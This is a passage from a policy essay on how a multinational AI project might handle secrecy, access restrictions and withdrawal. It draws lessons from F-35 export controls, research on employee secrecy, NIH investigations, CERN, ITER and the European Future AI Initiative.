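Britain had won a promise about what it could do with the aircraft, but the promise did not include the source code. *Impact of U.S. Export Control and Technology Transfer Regime* (Moore, Ito and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with British officials and industry staff a few years later. One official described a bilateral agreement, signed at the same time, that Britain regarded as morally, if not legally, binding. British officials had spent three years drawing up more than 500 detailed requirements for the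 negotiations. Then in 2009 the project office announced that it would not release the source codes. Some interviewees said Britain was still getting what it needed, while others doubted that this would last. One thought the country was too far into the project to change course.

Britain's threat probably worked because Britain made it before signing. A member of a joint AI project would likewise have the most influence before it committed its chips and researchers, so it would be wise to settle the access rules then. Witnesses have since told the UK Parliament that Britain's special status applied only while the aircraft was in development, and that Britain had 38 of the 2,000 people in the programme office.

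### How the restrictions felt from inside

The sixteen people in the study by Moore and colleagues described how the controls affected their daily work. Organizers told non-American staff to leave some meetings partway through, which once left a British firm represented by a single American employee. Another firm had to design a component without data on operating temperatures. Fifteen of the sixteen also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree).

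| Statement about the American rules | Industry average | Government average |
|---|---|---|
| They had a clear rationale | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| They made it harder to get necessary technical data | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| They complicated work with other companies | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| They significantly harmed relations with US officials | 3.0 | 3.0 |

This is a small group, chosen because the rules affected their work, and the companies checked their employees' comments before publication. Even so, the last row is surprising, because people who resented the rules mostly got on well with the Americans they dealt with. It may have helped that about 35 British staff were working at the project office, the main contractor and the test site, in posts that Americans would otherwise have filled.

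American controls made companies less willing to contribute. Several interviewees said that European firms were designing products without American parts to avoid the controls, and James Arbuthnot, the chairman of the Defence Committee, openly encouraged this. Firms also hesitated to bring their own technology to the F-35, because American rules might then restrict how they could use it elsewhere. One interviewee compared the effect to a drop of cyanide in a bucket of water. European partners were reluctant to share information about their missiles, much as Britain had withheld its results during the 1943 exchange dispute.

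A member can do the same in an AI project without giving notice. It might send its second-best researchers, or withhold a promising training method until it sees how the others behave. The project would have trouble even detecting this, because it would not know what the member had withheld.

### Employees and scientists under restrictions

Some secrecy rules seem to make people feel more responsible for a secret, and others less. Hannah (2005), in *Should I Keep a Secret?*, surveyed 111 employees of two high-tech organizations about access restrictions, which keep people away from secrets, and handling procedures, which tell people how to treat the secrets they have. Employees who were more familiar with the access restrictions felt less obliged to protect trade secrets, while those more familiar with the handling procedures felt more obliged. How strictly employees thought the organization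 enforced the rules affected both results.

One possible reason is that people take restricted access as a sign of distrust, but take instructions for handling a secret as a sign that someone has trusted them with it. But the study measured feelings of obligation, not leaks, and a correlation in a survey can't show that the restrictions caused the feelings. The employees also worked for companies and had no government that might call them home.

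Hannah's later work is closer to that situation. In *An Examination of the Factors that Influence Whether Newcomers Protect or Share Secrets* (2007), newcomers to a firm were more likely to share a former employer's secrets if they felt stronger obligations to the new employer and identified with it more. If their loyalties were balanced, they might share information in a way that let them believe they were being fair to both. A returning researcher's new employer may be their own country, to which they already feel more loyal than to the project, and years of being denied access to parts of the project would widen that difference.

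The best data on how national suspicion affects research come from American medicine. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, began contacting universities about scientists who had not reported foreign support. By July 2021 the disclosed cases involved at least 214 scientists, and 90 per cent of them concerned China. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared 35,140 American life scientists who had co-authors in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. They then checked whether the gap between the two groups changed after the investigations began.

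The scientists with Chinese collaborators later published about 2 per cent fewer medical and life-science papers than expected from the comparison, and citations to their papers in those fields fell by about 10 per cent. The drop did not differ between universities with publicly known investigations and other universities, so the caution seems to have spread well beyond the people under suspicion. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed said they had become unwilling to start projects with Chinese institutions and had moved to other topics. The affected scientists also seem to have become more likely to leave the United States, though few did.

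This is not a direct test of compartments either, because the NIH was looking for undisclosed funding, and Jia and colleagues measured output, not trust. Other scientists may have become less willing to cite the affected group, which would lower citations without any change in the research. The pandemic also overlapped with most of the period, although the decline began in 2019. The lesson for a joint project is that a measure aimed at a few people from one country can change the behaviour of many others. In 2024 the agency's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that Asian colleagues "may feel targeted and alienated", in a statement quoted in *Pandora's Box*.

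### A resignation from Anthropic

At least one AI researcher has publicly cited an employer's stance on a country as a reason for leaving. Yao Shunyu, a physicist, joined Anthropic in October 2024, resigned on 19 September 2025 and started at Google DeepMind ten days later. In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (Yao, 2025), Yao attributes about 40 per cent of the decision to strong disagreement with Anthropic's "anti-china statements", particularly a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". Yao believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with that description, but saw no way to stay.

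The other 60 per cent involved internal information that Yao could not disclose, so outsiders can't judge how much the statements mattered. Yao also moved to another American company, which is very different from taking know-how to a rival state. But as far as the account shows, nobody had restricted Yao's access because of nationality, and public language about a country still contributed to the departure. Members of a joint project will argue about one another in parliaments and newspapers, and their staff will read those arguments.

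There is less public evidence about nationality rules in AI hiring. Belfield notes that a private American company generally cannot discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it to. He expects the strictest government-style security, with windowless rooms, no personal devices and sometimes a citizenship requirement, to "severely impact recruitment and retention". The F-35 program shows one way this could happen. A British supplier with staff of 53 nationalities told Moore and colleagues that British law forbade it to ask applicants their nationality, while American rules required it to list nationalities. Another firm moved employees from certain countries to other work because it assumed that the US government would refuse them. An AI project with eight members could face this conflict under eight sets of employment law.

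### When protection makes departure more likely

If restrictions push members towards leaving, they raise the chance of the event they are supposed to insure against. Suppose a departing member would take secrets worth S, and that the project would also lose C, the value of the member's money, chips and staff. Restrictions protect a share s of the secrets but raise the chance of departure from p₀ to p₁. They reduce the expected loss only if

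p₁ × ((1 − s)S + C) < p₀ × (S + C)

Suppose the chance of departure without restrictions is 10 per cent, the secrets are worth $10 billion, and restrictions protect 60 per cent of them.

| Other losses if the member leaves (C) | Expected loss without restrictions | Chance of departure at which restrictions backfire |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | 25% |
| $5 billion | $1.5 billion | 16.7% |
| $20 billion | $3 billion | 12.5% |

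Restrictions are therefore most likely to backfire with the members that contribute the most. If one of them supplies $20 billion in chips and staff, even a rise from 10 to 13 per cent would leave the project worse off. Restrictions also slow research, which the calculation leaves out.

Nobody knows how far restrictions raise the chance of departure. They could even lower it, because a member that has learned little has less to build on by itself and so less reason to leave. Britain complained about the F-35 for years but stayed in the partnership. Turkey left in 2019 only because the United States removed it for buying Russian air-defence missiles.

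Belfield argues for strict security on the grounds that the leading member could go it alone instead, and that American officials might well prefer to if they thought allies would let secrets escape. He calls Klaus Fuchs, who had British citizenship, the figure who "haunts these concerns". He answers that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence and technology with NATO, with its AUKUS partners, Australia and Britain, and with the Five Eyes group of English-speaking allies, because they have satisfied it that their security is good enough. On this view, safeguards make sharing possible. The CFM56 engine fits the argument, since Washington approved the export of the engine's core only after General Electric offered tighter protection.

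This is a persuasive case for strict security against outsiders. It gives less support to nationality limits inside the project, because the allies in these examples earned access by meeting a standard. American officials may reply that an ally becomes an outsider on the day it leaves. Belfield would give allies what the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit", meaning they could object to American decisions or withdraw. They would probably have no formal share in making those decisions, so if their objections had no effect, withdrawing would be their only remaining option.

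### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to restrict fewer things. Several of the British interviewees wanted stricter controls on fewer items, and one suggested concentrating on the 10 to 15 most sensitive technologies. They accepted that such technologies needed protection, but resented controls on items as minor as nuts and bolts. In an AI project, the equivalent would be to guard the weights, the newest data mixtures and a few major ideas, and leave most other work open to all staff.

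Applying the same rules to every member, including the host, would remove the most obvious insult, but this is hard when members differ greatly in size. If one member supplies 80 of the project's 160 staff, and each member is limited to sixteen people in each of four compartments, that member can place only 64. The project would have to raise that member's cap, which would bring back the tiers, or turn away some of its researchers. Equal rules also have unequal effects, since the host keeps the machines regardless of who is on its access lists.

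An international security office could decide who gets access, using written criteria and staff from several members. On the F-35, British firms had to send requests through an American company to Washington, and typically waited six to nine months for an answer. An AI recipe could fall behind by about a factor of two in that time, so the office would need deadlines of days. It would also need the final say. One British official recalled that "some major, some place, said 'no'" to a request for helicopter data after the manufacturer, the US Army and the Secretary of Defense had all approved it.

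Such an office must follow members' national laws unless the members change them. Britain and the United States tried to ease their export controls with a defence trade treaty, ratified in 2010, but the list of items exempted from the treaty ran to six pages and covered many F-35 items. Like the project's other reviewers, the office's staff should each handle only one or two compartments.

Partners distrust sealed components partly because they can't see what has changed. Arbuthnot complained that nobody had told Britain when the Americans altered the size of the F-35's bomb bays. Inspection could help. Inspectors from two or three members could examine the software around a sealed model at the host's site, check it for a hidden off switch, and report only whether they found one. But the inspectors would learn some secrets. They also could not rule out hidden behaviour in the model, because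 nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code.

Anyone refused access should be able to appeal to someone who was not involved in the refusal. The US Defense Department described itself to GAO as a "court of appeals" for F-35 partners, although it was also the programme's main customer. When Arbuthnot's committee lobbied for reform, officials in Washington sent its members to Congress, Congress sent them to industry, and industry sent them back to the officials. A panel with a majority from uninvolved members would be fairer, but it could not always explain its decisions, because the reason for a refusal may be secret. Some British firms suspected that American companies were using security as an excuse to keep work for themselves, and unexplained refusals encourage that suspicion.

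The project could also widen access with time served. This would reward loyalty, and Hannah's work on newcomers suggests that people who identify strongly with the project are less likely to give away its secrets. But long-serving staff also know the most, and a government can recall them as easily as new recruits. A member that started with four compartments and gained one a year would have access to all ten after six years. Opening old work to everyone on its expiry date is safer, because staff see more each year without anyone having to judge whether their country has earned the access.

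## Open sharing at CERN, ITER and the European Future AI Initiative

A joint project could avoid most disputes over access by giving every member the right to use all its results. A departing member would still take a great deal of knowledge, but little that the others had meant to withhold. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, publishes its results for everyone. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, shares its technology mainly among its members. In December 2026 seven European states launched an AI laboratory that they also describe as open.

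### Publication at CERN

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* says the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". It also requires CERN to publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available.

Article II limits what CERN works on but not what readers do with the results. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow, also tries to limit how its results are used. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) quotes JINR's declaration that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes". An AI project could publish a model's weights on the same condition but could hardly enforce it against a foreign army that had downloaded them.

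CERN can publish its results openly because they do not replace its machines. Anyone can read the measured mass of the Higgs boson, but a physicist needs a collider to measure it more precisely, and the only one powerful enough is in CERN's 27-kilometre tunnel. By contrast, anyone with enough chips can use a published AI training recipe, and published weights can be used without a training run.

The end of CERN's cooperation with Russia shows what a country loses when it has to leave an open laboratory. Russia was an observer, never a member state, and its institutes took part under a cooperation agreement. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN's member states suspended its observer status. They later decided to let the agreement expire on 30 November 2024. This decision affected about 500 scientists at Russian institutes. CERN kept its separate agreement with JINR,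 although Russia is that institute's main funder.

The Russian institutes kept everything CERN had published and can still read its new papers. They lost access to the site, their computer accounts and their part in running the detectors. They also lost members' early access to data, which the large experiments release for outside research only about five years after collecting it.

CERN lost money that Russia had promised for upgrades and people who had built and maintained parts of the detectors, but it had few secrets to recover. The most bitter argument was over how to list Russian institutes as authors. For about a year after the invasion of Ukraine, the collider experiments could not agree, so they posted papers online but held them back from journals.

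### Sharing among ITER's members

ITER's members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and supply most of the reactor as finished components. Its founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), commits them to the "widest appropriate dissemination" of the knowledge they generate. An annex on information and intellectual property sets out who may use that knowledge. According to ITER's *Intellectual property*, members share it through licences or commercial arrangements, whose terms vary in strictness.

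The annex separates generated intellectual property, which comes from work under the agreement, from background intellectual property, which a member or its contractors developed earlier or elsewhere. Members must license generated property to one another on equal terms.

| Knowledge | Use in other members' public fusion research | Use in commercial fusion power |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Free and irrevocable licence | Licence on terms no worse than the owner offers others |
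| Background that ITER needs, if not confidential | Free and irrevocable licence | The owner must try to offer a licence |
| Confidential background, such as trade secrets | The owner must try to offer a licence or the finished item, for payment | The owner must try to offer a licence or the finished item |

Suppose a Japanese firm makes part of a magnet. If it invents a better weld under its ITER contract, a public laboratory in Korea can use the weld for fusion research without paying. If the firm already had the weld as a trade secret, it must let the ITER Organization use it to build, run and repair the reactor. The organization must keep confidential any papers the firm marks as such, and the Korean laboratory would have to negotiate a price to use the weld.

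These rules depend on good records. In a presentation to industry, ITER (2013) listed duties to identify the background property that members and their contractors use and to declare what they generate. A model contract from Fusion for Energy, the agency that supplies Europe's share of the reactor, passes these duties on to the contractor. It requires the contractor to report new results without delay, but only encourages the contractor to offer its background property for other commercial uses.

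ITER is much less open to outsiders. It has to publish its scientific results after allowing time for patent applications, but the free licences for technology go to members, who may sublicense it only within their own territory. Members have to agree unanimously on the rules for licensing generated intellectual property to companies from non-member countries.

The annex covers only documented know-how. The members evidently wanted undocumented know-how too, since they divided the manufacture of single components among several countries. Six of the seven made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets, and Europe and Korea are each building sections of one vacuum vessel. Dividing the work gives more countries practical experience, but it also means that products from more factories have to fit together. Mixed teams in an AI project would spread experience in much the same way.

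### Leaving ITER

The European Union, as host, has no right to withdraw from ITER, but any other member has been able to do so since October 2017, ten years after the agreement took effect. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice, so leaving takes between one and two years. The departing member still owes its full contribution to construction, and if it leaves once the reactor is operating, it must also pay its share of the cost of dismantling the reactor.

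The licences and duties in the annex continue for both sides after a member leaves. If the United States left, its public laboratories could keep using what the other members had already invented, and the other members could keep using American inventions. The United States would also have to keep protecting papers it had received in confidence. It would presumably have no claim to anything the others invented later.

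A joint AI project would benefit from the same irrevocable licences. If a member had contributed a filter that removes bad web pages from the training data, it could not demand the filter back when it left. The rule that bars the host from withdrawing is also worth copying, although a government willing to seize a data centre would probably ignore it. The long notice period would be safe only if the project cut off the departing member's access early.

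Background property would be harder to separate from generated property in AI than at ITER. A magnet arrives at ITER as a distinct object with its own paperwork. A model's weights depend on every member's data and on the project's methods, and nobody can remove a single contribution afterwards. The treaty would have to declare that the weights are generated property, whatever data went into them. Each member could list its background data and code before a training run started.

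No ITER member has withdrawn, so these withdrawal terms are untested. Britain lost its place after Brexit and decided in 2023 not to return, but the terms did not apply to it because it had taken part through Euratom and was never a member in its own right.

### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes an open, non-profit laboratory that will base its work on open science. EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Private founders, including the German technology company Schwarz Digits and the American chip maker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating states plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year from public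 computers for five years.

That is as much computing as about 11,400 chips would do running nonstop for a year (100 million ÷ 8,760 hours). Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, already has 24,000 chips. The budget is also small for frontier AI, since Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run of 2027 would cost $2.8 billion. But EFAI does not plan to compete on size. Its founders want it to look beyond large language models and do research that is too slow to pay off for venture capital and needs more computing and engineering than a university can provide.

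Openness is fairly safe for a laboratory of this kind, because it is unlikely to own the world's most capable model. But with 11,400 chips, it could still discover an important idea, such as a successor to the transformer.

The founders do not seem to have published any rules on intellectual property, membership or exit. They plan to set EFAI up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form for joint projects by EU member states. This requires written statutes and the Commission's approval. Paperjam's *IA* reports that each state's exact commitment is still open, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory is expected to begin work in the second quarter of 2027. The founders will have to settle in the statutes whether "open science" includes weights and training code or only papers. The statutes should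 also cover computing, since a departing state could stop lending its supercomputer.

Open sharing may conflict with EFAI's other aims. Its founders want to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty and produce European start-ups, but an American company with ten times as many chips could use a published method on the same day as a start-up in Warsaw. The start-up's main advantage would be employees who had worked at EFAI and learned what the papers leave out.

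*Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) on an earlier Franco-German plan, recommended a less open laboratory. It proposed teams of mixed nationality on CERN's model, but it also recommended that the laboratory take on "security-sensitive and dual-use work", which it warned would attract spies. If EFAI accepts such work, it will need to keep some of the results secret.

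### What openness would do to an AI project

Belfield objects that CERN and ITER lack AI's military importance. This is a strong objection, especially to the comparison with CERN, because a better measurement of the Higgs boson has no obvious military use. ITER's members do promise to use its technology only for peaceful purposes, but commercial fusion power is still a long way off. An AI model that finds flaws in software could be useful to an intelligence agency as soon as its training ends.

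The comparison with CERN works better for sharing machines. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025) describes the planned gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI" because they would let scientists and smaller companies, as well as the largest firms, develop very large models. A state could share its data centres in this way without promising to publish every model trained in them.

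Supporters of openness argue that it attracts researchers. The Franco-German plan, as CFG quotes it, listed "scientific freedom" next to competitive salaries. The argument is plausible because scientists build their careers on published work. But nobody seems to have measured how many leading AI researchers would accept a lower salary for permission to publish, and the most secretive companies have had little trouble hiring.

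Openness also removes disputes over who may see what, and the approvals and appeals they involve. CERN's quarrel over author lists suggests that members would still argue about other things, but a dispute over credit does not prevent an engineer from fixing a training run, as a dispute over access can.

Publishing is dangerous because nobody can undo it. Suppose the project finds a training method that makes models much better at breaking into computers. Under CERN's rule, every government and criminal group could read it. Under ITER's rule, only the members would receive it, but each could leave with a permanent licence, bound by a promise to use the method peacefully. ITER can limit its free licences to fusion research because a fusion magnet has few other uses. But the same AI training method can produce a model that repairs software and one that attacks it, so a licence limited to "defensive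 research" would restrict very little in practice.

Secrecy might protect such a method for only a few months, but that may be long enough to fix the most important software before attackers get the same tools.

### Why members would still pay

If outsiders can use everything for free, a finance minister may ask why the country should remain a member. Suppose eight members each pay $1 billion a year for results worth $3 billion to each, a net gain of $2 billion each. If one leaves, the project's output falls by an eighth. A former member that can use a share f of the remaining results gets 3 × ⅞ × f, or about 2.6f billion dollars, without paying. Leaving is better for it if f is more than about 76 per cent.

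These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out everything a member gets besides results. CERN's member states also get jobs for their citizens, contracts for their companies and a vote on what to build next. Most have stayed, but Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, largely because of the cost. Spain rejoined in 1983. CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web in 1993, and many of the companies that later profited most from the web were American, although the United States has never been a member.

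An open AI project could keep its members by reserving computing power for them instead of knowledge. Belfield sees the main incentive to join as access to the advanced chips needed to train frontier models and run them for many users. Abecassis and colleagues point out that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, while the cost of running it rises with the number of users. A project could therefore publish a method and still offer only its members cheap computing to use it. Cheap computing would not keep a member that already had plenty of chips, and such a member could also do the most with the published results after leaving.

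### A mix of open and restricted work

A project could set different rules for different kinds of knowledge. It could publish its basic science and safety results, share most methods among members as ITER does, and restrict the weights and a short list of recipes. The arrangement below is a suggestion, and none of these organisations has adopted it for AI.

| Material | Who may use it | What happens if a member leaves |
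|---|---|---|
| Basic science and safety results | Everyone | Nothing changes |
| Most training code, tools and methods | All members, under equal licences | The member keeps what it had but receives nothing new |
| Data and code that a member brought in | The project, and other members by licence | The member keeps ownership and the project keeps its licence |
| Weights, the newest data mixtures and a few major ideas | People on short access lists | The member returns all copies and keeps the secrets until they expire |

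The case for publishing safety results is strongest when a member leaves. A former member that trains its own models carelessly could harm everyone, so the remaining members benefit if it knows how to test models and stop them from cheating on their tasks. Some safety work would still need editing before publication. For example, if a test showed that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the project could publish that finding but withhold the test's questions and answers.

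Sharing most methods among members would avoid much of the delay and distrust that full partition causes, and a short list of restricted methods is easier to guard. For example, three teams of about three people each, out of a staff of 160, might handle the restricted recipes. If the project filled these posts at random, a member with twenty staff would on average have somebody in one of the three teams, and would have about a 3 per cent chance of having somebody in all three. In the earlier example with ten equal compartments, the same member had somebody in nearly nine. The project could keep most members' staff out of all three teams by choosing the nine people deliberately, but it would then have to explain to those members why they were excluded.

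The project would give up some protection in return. A departing member would have a legal right to most of the methods it had seen, and its staff would know how to use them. If it had the chips, it could build a capable model, perhaps one a year behind. The arrangement therefore suits a project that mainly wants to protect a lead or a few dangerous capabilities, but not one that wants to keep a former member from training a frontier model at all.

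The hardest part may be keeping the list of restricted recipes short. After a quarrel, the members with the most to lose would propose additions, and security officials would seldom see a reason to remove anything. The treaty could limit the list to ten recipes, so that anyone who wanted to add another would have to name one to release to all members. A method that makes an attack much easier may also turn up in a team whose work is otherwise open, so the treaty could let a small group of reviewers restrict a new discovery for 30 days while the members decide.
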